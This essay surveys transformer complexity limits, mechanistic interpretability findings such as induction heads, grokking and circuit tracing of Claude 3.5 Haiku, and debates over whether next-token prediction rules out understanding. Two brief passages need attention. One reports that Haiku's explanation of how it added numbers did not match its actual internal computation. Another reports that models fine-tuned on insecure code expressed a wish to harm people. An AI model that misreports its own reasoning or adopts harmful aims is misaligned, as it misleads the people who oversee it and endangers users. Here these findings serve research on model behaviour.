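The claim that a transformer can't do it is conditional, because nobody has proved that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) notes that theorists can't yet prove strong limits even for majority-type circuits of depth three. In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both used AI to prove VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about circuits that add and multiply. But the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the result doesn't provide a technique for separating traditional classes. Aaronson, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), expects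 a proof of P ≠ NP before long. Such a proof would not by itself settle whether TC⁰ equals NC¹, although its methods might help. Most theorists expect the two classes to differ, so this gap in the argument is probably not fatal.

A bigger problem is that the limit concerns inputs of unbounded length. It means that no single set of weights works for every length, but it doesn't determine the length at which a particular model fails. With the pairing method, 20 rounds are enough for a million swaps, and many models have more than 20 layers. Suitable weights could therefore exist for any series of swaps that fits into a real context window, even if training doesn't produce them.

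The AC⁰ limit illustrates the same point without depending on a conjecture. Real models use a fixed number of bits, so they can't compute a majority over inputs of every length. But small transformers trained by Altabaa and colleagues learned to compute majorities, even on inputs longer than those in their training data.

The argument also assumes that the model answers in a single pass. Current reasoning models write long chains of thought, and a chain whose length is proportional to the number of swaps is enough to track the objects. Whether the written steps reflect the computation behind the answer is a separate question.

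Failing to solve a long problem in one pass doesn't show an inability to reason. A person who had to give the final arrangement after a glance at 1,000 swaps would fail too, but given time would work through the list, perhaps with a pencil. A critic could reply that people know a procedure that works at any length, while a model may have learned one that fails on long problems. This is a better objection, but it concerns what a trained model has learned, so answering it requires testing that model. For the same reason, the proof that transformers with long chains of thought can solve every problem in P doesn't show that any existing model reasons.

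The limits do show when a model needs consecutive steps. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no amount of training data will let a transformer with a fixed number of layers solve the five-object problem at every length in one pass. Neither blank tokens nor a vote among many runs will help. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) compared voting with longer reasoning on a related task, in which a model reads a list of links between points and has to say which of two points is connected to a starting point. One sufficiently long chain solves the task. If TC⁰ doesn't contain every problem solvable with very little memory, a vote among many chains of constant length does hardly better than chance, because counting votes only adds another level of majority gates.

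Mirtaheri and colleagues also analyzed a simplified model in which each step of a chain looks up the neighbours of one point. If the links form two separate paths of length $L$, $L-1$ lookups are enough to find the answer, but a chain with $(L-2)/2$ or fewer is right exactly half the time. They also tested a small transformer trained for the task and a 32-billion-weight reasoning model from DeepSeek on graphs with more branches. For both, within a certain range of lengths, slightly shorter chains required many more chains to reach the same accuracy. When they trained transformers on the task with reinforcement learning, the chains gradually became longer.

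## What trained transformers have been found to do inside

Researchers can't tell which procedures a transformer has learned just from knowing how it is built and trained, so they study it as it runs. They can read every number inside the network, change some of them, and see what happens to the output. This field is called mechanistic interpretability. Its most complete explanations are of small networks trained on a single task. For large language models, researchers have traced only parts of the computation.

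### Probes, interventions and circuits

A probe is a classifier that reads a model's internal vectors. After a model processes "The keys to the cabinet", a probe might detect from the last vector that the subject is plural, even if the model does not use that information to choose between "is" and "are". Millière and Buckner therefore describe probing on its own as merely correlational. They cite an experiment in which researchers erased information about singular and plural from a model's vectors. The model became worse at making verbs agree with their subjects, which is strong evidence that it had been using that information.

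An intervention is a deliberate change to a model's internal workings. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by replacing a head's output with zeros or with its average over many texts. Patching copies part of the model's internal state from a run on one input into a run on another. Steering strengthens or weakens a chosen direction in the vectors. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe an example of steering. Researchers at Anthropic found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. When they fixed its strength at ten times the normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge.

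A circuit is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Researchers often test whether a proposed circuit is necessary for a task by ablating it and checking whether the model does worse. To test whether the circuit is sufficient, they ablate everything else and check whether the model still does the task.

### Induction heads

An induction head continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If "A B" has appeared and "A" comes up again, the head raises the probability of "B". *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", where the next word should be "Sally".

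Copying "Sally" from an earlier "Aunt Sally" after a second "Aunt" takes two heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a head at each position attends to the previous token and adds information about it to the residual stream, so the vector for "Sally" also records that "Aunt" came just before it. In the later layer, the induction head at the second "Aunt" has a query that matches this record, so it attends to "Sally" and raises that word's logit. The first layer couldn't do this alone, because the key for "Sally" there depends only on the word itself and its position.

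The pair of heads can repeat sequences that never occurred in training because it relies on what came earlier in the prompt. This is a simple form of in-context learning, or learning from the prompt alone. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that induction heads play a major part in in-context learning generally, including in large models and in tasks beyond literal copying. The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) notes that the heads and the ability occur together, which is part of the evidence for this claim. It adds that this account covers only attention heads, not the feed-forward layers.

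Ablation provides more direct evidence. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested language models on artificial token sequences whose structure they had to infer from the prompt. With all their induction heads set to zero, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights predicted no better than chance. A model with 3 billion weights did much worse but still beat chance, so it must have had some other way of using the prompt. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little or no effect, so the drop wasn't just the general damage that removing any part of a network might do. This is good evidence that induction heads matter for the sequences tested, but it doesn't show that they matter as much when a model learns to translate from a few examples.

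In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied how induction heads form during training in a simplified two-layer transformer. They proved that training on their task can change the weights in only 19 independent ways, and found that 3 of these account for how an induction head emerges. The time an induction head takes to emerge grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time.

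### Adding numbers on a circle

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. With a modulus of 113, the sum of 100 and 20 is 7, the remainder when 120 is divided by 113. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on this task with the numbers from 0 to 112. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest, so memorizing the training answers was not enough to do well on the test.

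The trained network converts each number $a$ into an angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is a whole number called the frequency. The vector for $a$ contains the cosine and sine of this angle. The two inputs $a$ and $b$ then have the angles $\theta = w_k a$ and $\varphi = w_k b$, and attention and the feed-forward layer combine them using the identity

$$\cos(\theta+\varphi) = \cos\theta\,\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\,\sin\varphi$$

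and a similar one for the sine. Adding 113 to a number turns its angle by a whole number of full circles, so the network gets the remainder without having to divide. For every possible answer $c$, the output matrix then computes

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

which has its maximum of 1 when $c$ is correct.

One frequency doesn't separate the answers well. With $k = 14$, an answer that is 8 too high is off by 112/113 of a full circle, so it scores almost as well as the correct one. The network therefore used five frequencies and added up the results. The table shows the cosines for three possible answers, assuming that all five frequencies count equally:

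| Frequency $k$ | Correct answer | 1 too high | 8 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Sum | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

A weighted sum of these cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's logits. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%. Nanda and colleagues also removed the ten directions in the feed-forward output that carry the five cosines and five sines, which raised the loss to 5.27, above the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers the same probability.

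The network learned the training pairs early but kept failing on the test pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its test accuracy rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a delayed jump grokking. According to Beckmann and Queloz, a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on vacation.

Nanda and colleagues found that the underlying change was gradual. Throughout training, they measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and how well it did on the training pairs without them. For the first 1,400 passes, it memorized the pairs without using the frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, it relied on them more and more, although its test results hardly changed. Training then removed the memorized answers, and test performance jumped. The probable cause is weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights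 during training, because the trigonometric method needs smaller weights than memorization. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, grokking didn't occur. With enough training data, performance on training and test pairs improved together.

Other networks add with a variant known as the "pizza" circuit, which averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. One network can contain both kinds of circuit. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the two are versions of the same general method. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and a few such sets together leave only one candidate. In their experiments, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

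Modular multiplication seemed messier, because networks trained on it appeared to use all the frequencies at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this impression to the mathematical tool researchers had used, which suits addition. A tool suited to multiplication shows that the network converts multiplication into addition by adding exponents. With a modulus of 7, for example, 2 is the remainder of $3^2$ and 6 is the remainder of $3^3$. Their product therefore has the same remainder as $3^{2+3} = 243$, and that remainder is 5.

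### Following a chain of variables

Computer programs also require keeping track of which value belongs to which name. A conventional computer stores each value at an address in memory. Critics of neural networks have long doubted that networks without such a memory could handle variables systematically.

Wu, Geiger and Millière trained a 12-layer transformer with 37.8 million weights on 17-line programs (*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, 2025). A program might contain the lines "b = 8", "q = b" and "z = q", scattered among irrelevant assignments, and end with a query for the value of z. The longest chains of linked assignments had four steps.

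For the first 800 training steps, the model learned only that the answer is a digit, and was right about 12% of the time. Its accuracy then jumped to 56%, mainly because it picked the number on the first or second line, which was often correct given how the researchers generated the programs. A second jump began after about 14,000 steps and eventually took accuracy above 99.9%.

To see how the final model did this, Wu and colleagues ran it on a second version of each program with one number changed, for example from 8 to 3, and copied parts of its internal state from that run into the original run. If the output changed to 3, the copied part had carried the value. In programs where picking an early line would fail, heads in layers 6 to 9 moved the value along the chain from one assignment to the next, and heads in layer 11 moved it to the position of the answer. The same head handled the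 second and third steps, which suggests that the model represents values similarly at each step.

Wu and colleagues also found that 10 directions in the vectors encode digits and 26 encode variable names. Swapping only the digit directions between two programs changed the output as predicted in 92% of cases, and swapping the name directions did so in 87%. The model had apparently learned to use its residual stream as a kind of addressable memory.

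However, the explanation is incomplete, because the patching experiments could not trace the value past the second assignment in programs with four steps. The model also kept its early shortcut. When the answer was on the first line, patching the final position right after the first layer changed the output in over 80% of cases. In the modular addition network, by contrast, training removed the memorized answers after the general method had formed.

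### A circuit for syllogisms

The last two networks each learned a single artificial task. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, looked for a reasoning circuit in GPT-2 Medium, an ordinary language model with 345 million weights. They gave it prompts such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and checked whether it assigned C a higher logit than B.

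The model first tends towards the wrong answer, B. Heads that work like induction heads find the earlier words "A are" and favour B because it followed them. Other induction heads detect that B occurs twice. At the position of C, a head in layer 11 attends to the B just before it and writes information that makes B less likely as the answer. Later heads carry this information and C itself to the end of the prompt. Kim and colleagues call the process error correction, and note that it differs from the way an expert would apply rules of logic.

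Ablating the heads in this circuit made the model do worse, but ablating all the other heads instead left it doing as well as the full model. Both results held with numbers in place of the letters, with "Each ... is" in place of "All ... are", and with real words in true premises, such as "All men are humans".

With false premises, such as "All people are blond", the circuit was still necessary but no longer sufficient, so other heads must also contribute. To test whether they help or interfere, Kim and colleagues replaced the subject of the syllogism ("men" or A), which has no bearing on whether C is right. This had almost no effect on average when the syllogism used letters, but with real words it reduced the logit advantage of the right answer by 0.66, although the effect varied widely from case to case. They conclude that what the model has learned about the world can contaminate its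 reasoning circuit.

Fifteen forms of syllogism are valid whatever their terms refer to. GPT-2 Medium favoured the right answer at least 60% of the time on only four of them, and for those four the circuit was both necessary and sufficient. Choosing randomly between the two terms would score 50%, so even the model's 67% on the form above is modest. On the hardest form it scored 4%. Llama 3.2, with a billion weights, scored 100% on syllogisms with letters, and information flowed through it in a similar pattern to GPT-2's. Qwen 2.5 also suppressed B, but at the last position of the prompt. Kim and colleagues conclude that language models learn reasoning mechanisms that transfer between types of syllogism, but that these are not abstract principles of logic.

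### Tracing Claude 3.5 Haiku

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a general-purpose commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, is hard to study component by component, partly because a single feed-forward unit often responds to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for the feed-forward layers with 30 million units called features. Only about 235 are active at a typical token. Researchers can often label a feature, for example as "Texas" or "number ending in 6", by looking at the texts that activate it.

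For a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues fix the attention weights at their values in the original model and add correction terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce. They can then calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output, and they keep only the most important connections. Because the resulting graph describes the substitute rather than Haiku itself, they treat it as a hypothesis and test it by strengthening or weakening the same features in Haiku.

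**Two-step recall.** In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the output changed to "Sacramento". Haiku had therefore used the state as an intermediate step. The graph also showed a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

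**Shared features across languages.** Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same features were active in all three languages. They then replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt. Haiku gave a suitable synonym in each language, although the replacement features needed about four times their usual strength. The shared features were often more directly connected to English words than to words in the other languages.

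**Planning a rhyme.** After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there made Haiku end the line with "habit" instead. Suppressing them at other positions had no effect on the last word. The "rabbit" features also influenced earlier words in the line, such as "like".

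In a random sample of 25 poems, Lindsey and colleagues added features for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break. Haiku ended the next line with the added word 70% of the time, as in "And all the world is wet and green". They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either Haiku doesn't always plan, or their method missed the relevant features.

**Addition.** Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining two results. One group of features estimates the sum at around 92. Another responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and indicates that the sum ends in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. This method differs from both the one children learn at school and the small network's use of circles.

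Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" changed the output to 98, which was still about the right size but ended in the digit that 9 + 9 would give. Ameisen and colleagues point out that this interpretation has limits, because suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91 instead of the 92 it predicts. They found several overlapping rules of thumb and hardly any features that represented the complete answer before the last layers. This agrees with earlier work by other researchers that described language models' arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics".

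These heuristics are also active outside arithmetic questions. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was active in a list of academic references, where Haiku had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's numbering implies a year 0 of 1959, and adding 36 gives 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, Haiku predicted 1998.

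When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Haiku replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues traced the answer in this longer conversation and found the same parallel paths as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, but learned to do addition separately. Haiku gave this explanation after it had answered, whereas a chain of thought comes before the answer and serves as input for it, so the example doesn't show that the steps in a chain of thought are equally inaccurate.

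### What tracing misses

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published selected successes, and even these graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The cases show that such mechanisms exist in Haiku, but not how common they are.

The substitute is also only approximate, reconstructing Haiku's feed-forward outputs with an average error of 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues ran the substitute for a smaller 18-layer model without correction terms. In a test that excluded easy predictions, its most likely next token matched the original model's half the time. The best substitute in *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, a replication by the interpretability company Goodfire, reached 59%.

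Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to the substitute and the original and compared the effects, because the two could produce matching outputs in different ways. The effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over the following layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for short chains of influence than for long ones. The strongest evidence for the Dallas and rhyming examples comes from the changes in the output of Haiku itself.

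Because the method holds attention weights fixed, it can't explain why a head attends to one token rather than another. For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the graph shows that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the head found it by matching the current "Aunt" with the earlier one, which is the defining behavior of an induction head. Likewise, the graph for a multiple-choice question shows that Haiku chose option B because a feature had marked it as correct, but not how the model identified it as correct.

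Labelling the features is difficult too. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during", and found no feature that was active for all of them. Researchers have to group many narrower features by hand to get a single "say 'during'" feature. Even in arithmetic, the team at first thought that one feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it actually represented adding a 6 and a 9.

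Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe replications and extensions of the method by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode. Circuit tracing may also be possible without a substitute for the model's own units. Ameisen and colleagues had found that their features gave much better results than the model's own feed-forward units. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that a model's own units can describe its computation as sparsely as the features from sparse autoencoders, a related and widely used technique. They use this to trace circuits directly in the original units, which avoids the errors introduced by reconstructing them.

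## Does predicting the next token rule out understanding?

Tracing a model's computation is slow work. If one popular argument is right, it is also unnecessary, because the training objective already shows that language models understand nothing:

1. Developers train a language model to predict the next token.
2. Therefore, all the model does is predict tokens.
3. Predicting tokens requires no understanding.
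4. Therefore, the model has no understanding.

Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, quote David Leslie's version of this argument. Leslie writes that the models "stitch together vectorized symbol strings based on the probabilities of their co-occurrence", and concludes that they lack basic capacities such as semantics. The argument would rule out almost every sense of "understanding", since on this view the model does nothing except predict.

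### What the training rewards

During pretraining, developers train models to predict the next token. They do the same in the part of post-training that uses example conversations, where the model learns to predict the tokens of good replies. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes a complete answer, which doesn't have to match any existing text. A program or another model scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

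Reinforcement learning can take up much of a model's training. *LLMs are not just statistical pattern matchers* (2025) gives the example of Grok 4, whose developers spent half of their training computation on it. It can also help a model learn things that prediction alone teaches poorly. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), transformers trained with next-token prediction and then reinforcement learning became better at computing the parity of 50 bits than those trained with prediction alone.

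The essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* mentions a common reply, that post-training only adds layers to a machine that still runs on next-token prediction. The reply has some force because, as Millière and Buckner note, a model trained only to predict text may already be able to translate or solve mathematical problems. Pointing to post-training is therefore not enough to refute the argument.

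### The task and the procedure

"All the model does is predict tokens" is true if it means that every pass through the network ends in probabilities for the next token. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, quote the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, who calls this "an engineering fact" but adds that next-token prediction is enough to solve reasoning problems the model has never seen. The statement can be true in this sense and still be compatible with very sophisticated processing.

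The argument needs the stronger claim that nothing more sophisticated than prediction goes on inside the model. Millière and Buckner call inferring this claim from the training objective the redescription fallacy. They say the inference ignores post-training, which optimizes the model for other things, and mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a complete description of what the system does.

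The neuroscientist David Marr held that a full explanation of an information-processing system has three levels. The computational level describes what problem the system solves and why. The algorithmic level describes how it represents the problem and what procedure it uses. The implementational level describes the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Knowing the problem doesn't tell us the procedure, because two systems, such as an abacus and an electronic calculator, can solve the same problem by different procedures.

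"Next-token prediction" describes the problem a model is trained to solve, not how the model solves it. Nanda and colleagues' modular addition network had the same objective throughout its training, but it first memorized answers and later calculated them using angles. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly compares describing a language model by its objective to describing a river as "just gravity acting on water", which is true but doesn't explain the river's course.

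Predicting a token can take an elaborate procedure. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The model tracks how many characters are in the line and compares this with the expected length. It represents the count as a position on a coiled curve in a six-dimensional space and makes the comparison by rotating the curve. In another example, Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme before it writes the line.

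Grzankowski and colleagues object to the claim that language models "just" predict the next token. If we should always prefer the lowest-level description, they argue, we should call the models number crunchers, not token predictors. We call them token predictors because developers optimized them to predict tokens. But developers then optimize them to answer questions and give advice, so by the same reasoning they are question answerers too. They compare this to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers started improving it as a toy. This is a good reason to describe the models as more than token predictors, but it doesn't show that they understand the questions they answer.

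They also argue that next-token prediction can't explain why models differ in what they can do. Suppose one model learns to answer questions about baseball and another to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, but only the second can tell you how to whisk an egg. A sceptic could answer that the models' training data explains the difference. That is probably right, but the explanation then has to include what each model learned from its data.

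Keller and Eisenmann compare next-token prediction to evolution, which selects for survival and reproduction but has produced animals that defend territory and form social bonds. A simple objective can lead to complicated behaviour. But the same selection also produced bacteria, so the comparison gives no reason to think that language models in particular understand anything.

### How much prediction requires

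An n-gram model predicts tokens by counting how often sequences of them occur, which requires no understanding. Predicting as well as a modern language model does may require understanding. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model has to understand the algorithm for multiplication to accurately continue a text that starts with "What is 347 × 28?" and the beginning of a worked solution. In another of their examples, Linda asks an ex-colleague to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. Continuing that story requires keeping track of what each of them believes and wants.

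This reasoning works better for perfect prediction than for the prediction that training achieves. Because the loss is an average, a model can have a low loss and still get unusual calculations wrong. For common calculations, rules of thumb may be enough, as in Haiku's addition. Training therefore pushes a model toward learning general procedures, but doesn't guarantee that it learns them.

Even if predicting the next token never required understanding, a model could still have some. Opening a door requires no knowledge of engineering, but some people who open doors are engineers. To conclude that a model has no understanding, one would have to show that nothing happens inside it beyond what prediction requires, and one can't infer that from the training objective.

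### Embers of autoregression

Sceptics have a better argument if they use the training objective to predict a model's behavior and then test the prediction. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) did this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Embers of Autoregression*. Autoregression means predicting each word from the ones before it. McCoy and colleagues compare its effects to human back pain, which biologists attribute partly to walking upright with a body plan that evolved for four legs. Similarly, a system optimized to predict internet text might have characteristic weaknesses when people use it for something else.

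One of their tasks was to decode a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". Each coded message has exactly one correct solution, so it shouldn't matter how ordinary the solution sounds. McCoy and colleagues predicted that it would matter, using Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})\, P(\text{output})$$

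The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate sentence fits the coded message, and the second measures how probable that sentence is in general. A perfect decoder would give every wrong sentence a fit of zero. But suppose a model's estimates of fit are rough, so that the correct sentence scores only ten times as high as a wrong one. If the wrong sentence is a hundred times as probable in general, the model will favor it by ten to one. McCoy and colleagues' analysis is at Marr's computational level, so they don't claim that the models calculate these two factors.

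To test the prediction, the researchers took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They made less probable versions by replacing words ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?") and then by shuffling the words. When each letter was shifted 13 places in the alphabet, GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of the most probable sentences but only 13% of the least probable. When it had to reverse a list of words, its accuracy fell from 97% for the most probable sentences to 53% for the least probable.

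GPT-4 also did much better on common versions of a task than on rare ones:

| Task | Common version | Accuracy | Rare version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | Shift of 3 | 76% | Shift of 2 | 2% |
| Form an acronym | First letters | 76% | Second letters | 3% |
| Calculate a linear function | $\frac{9}{5}x + 32$ | 33% | $\frac{7}{5}x + 31$ | 0% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse order | 32% |

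The common function converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Of the 25 possible shifts in a shift cipher, GPT-4 scored 50% or more on 1, 3 and 13, the three most common on the internet, and below 3% on all others. Its mistakes were often fluent. When "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" was encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

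Difficulty doesn't explain these gaps well, since a shift of 2 is no harder than a shift of 3. The models read tokens instead of letters, but that doesn't explain the gaps well either, because GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of a set of single-token words correctly. Sorting numbers provides a further check, since web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 was about equally good at both.

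A person who can undo shifts of 1 and 3 can also undo a shift of 2. When it answered directly, GPT-4 evidently wasn't using a procedure that works for any shift. McCoy and colleagues claim that improbable cases are harder for the models, not that the models can't handle them. The researchers mostly used simple prompts that didn't ask for written steps.

Better performance on common tasks is also weaker evidence about the training objective than better performance when the correct answer is probable. Neural networks generally do better with more examples, and people with more practice, whatever they are learning. A preference for probable answers, even when only one answer can be right, is more distinctive of a system trained to predict text.

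### After training for reasoning

If these weaknesses come from the objective, changing the objective should reduce them. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests with a preview version of o1, an OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to write a chain of thought. The o1 preview scored 99.9% on acronyms from second letters, where GPT-4 had scored 3%. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable.

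The effect of task frequency had mostly disappeared, but it returned when the tasks got harder. For instance, when all the words began with "i", o1 was better at sorting them in alphabetical order than in reverse alphabetical order. It also wrote far more tokens to form acronyms from second letters than from first letters, although it was almost always right on both.

McCoy and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the remaining sensitivity. The model may drift towards probable text while writing its chain of thought, or it may favour chains that lead to a plausible-sounding answer. They propose running such steps in ordinary program code, which does not depend on probabilistic judgments.

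Better instructions can also narrow the gap. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) tested prompts that spell out a strategy for a whole type of task. On the cipher, these prompts helped most with uncommon shifts, possibly because they explained what to do at the end of the alphabet. They also helped some weaker reasoning models, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. But with a shift of 10, they helped Llama 3.1 405B and made GPT-4o perform worse. All these models are well behind the best of late 2026, so the results don't show how strong the effect is today.

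These experiments show that the next-token objective can affect a model's behaviour even after further training, but they don't show that the objective rules out understanding. People are also more likely to accept an invalid syllogism if they find its conclusion believable, as Millière and Buckner point out, but we don't conclude from this that people can't reason.

### Four popular descriptions

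Several familiar descriptions of language models seem to say what the models really are. They are easier to compare by what each would lead us to expect:

| Description | What it asserts | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | The model produces likely continuations of a text | Better results when the correct answer is probable text |
| Compressed copy of the web | The weights hold an incomplete summary of the training text | Common content survives, while rare details disappear or turn into plausible substitutes |
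| Cultural technology | The model gives people access to what others have written, as print and libraries do | Good results in common situations, worse ones in rare or new situations |
| Role-player | The model simulates a character, the assistant | Training on one kind of behaviour changes how the character behaves elsewhere |

The cipher results fit the description "autocomplete" well. But that description fits a phone keyboard equally well, so it doesn't show how much a particular model can do.

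The writer Ted Chiang called the models "blurry JPEGs" of the web, after an image format that discards detail to save space. Kelly makes a related argument that compression keeps the statistical structure of text but loses the link between a statement and the evidence for it. A model can therefore appear to cite a source without having taken the claim from it. Compression doesn't rule out learning general procedures, though, because a rule for adding numbers takes up less space than a long table of sums.

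Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, argue that we should compare large models to writing, markets and bureaucracies rather than to intelligent agents. They worry that the models could make culture more uniform. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* adds that a model may give no sign that it has reached a situation it handles badly. Both make much the same prediction about rare cases as McCoy and colleagues, so we can't use the cipher results to decide between "cultural technology" and "autocomplete".

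Describing a model's role in society also doesn't tell us what happens inside it. Farrell and colleagues go further and say that large models have no conception of truth and falsity. Keller and Eisenmann describe a probe that used vectors from the twelfth layer of a small Llama model to distinguish true from false statements with 94% accuracy. The information is therefore present in the model, whether or not the model uses it.

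The role-player description makes the most distinctive predictions. Marks and colleagues propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them. They cite experiments in which models trained to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests also began to express a wish to harm people. This didn't happen when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code. On their account, putting security holes in someone's program suggests a malicious character unless the person asked for them.

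Marks and colleagues attribute beliefs and goals to the character the network plays rather than to the network itself. The network's abilities are still real. An actor can play a mathematician without knowing any mathematics because someone else has written the lines, but a model that plays one has to come up with the proof itself. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their description is, and in particular whether the network could have goals apart from the character's.

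## Pattern matching, memorisation and generalisation

Critics who call language models "pattern matchers" may mean any of several things. One is that a model recites memorized text. Another is that it interpolates, handling a new case only if the case resembles many of its training examples. A model that has seen thousands of two-digit sums might add 47 and 38 correctly even if that sum never came up in training, but fail with 40-digit numbers. Getting those right would be extrapolation, which means making good predictions where there was little or no training data.

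"Pattern matching" can also describe the procedure a model uses. Millière and Buckner draw on the philosopher Nicholas Shea's distinction between computations that depend on particular content and those that work for any content. A model that has learned to continue "Curiosity killed the" with "cat" has learned something only about those words. The logical rule that "Q" follows from "if P, then Q" and "P" applies whatever P and Q stand for.

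Claims about memorisation and generalisation each need their own evidence. A model that reproduces a memorised paragraph may still be able to do more than recite. Failure on 40-digit sums doesn't rule out a general rule for addition, because someone who knows how to add can still make a mistake in a long sum. The right description can also change during training, as it did for the network that first memorised modular sums and later calculated them.

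### How much a model can memorize

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations using a database of every possible exchange. Whatever a user types, the machine finds the matching string and prints the stored reply. Block used the example to argue that a machine could pass a conversational test of intelligence without being intelligent.

A language model can't literally be such a machine, because the database would be far too big. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ sequences of 20 tokens. Most of them are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each point, conversations of 100 tokens would need $10^{100}$ entries.

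Models do memorize some text, and Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much they can hold. Checking whether a model can output a passage is not enough, they argue, because a model can also give the right answer to a sum it has never seen. They measured compression instead. A model that gives a text the probability $p$ can encode it in $-\log_2 p$ bits. The amount a model has memorized about a text $x$ is the number of bits it saves compared with a reference model, which represents general knowledge of such texts:

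$$M(x) = \log_2 \frac{\max\big(p_{\text{model}}(x),\, p_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

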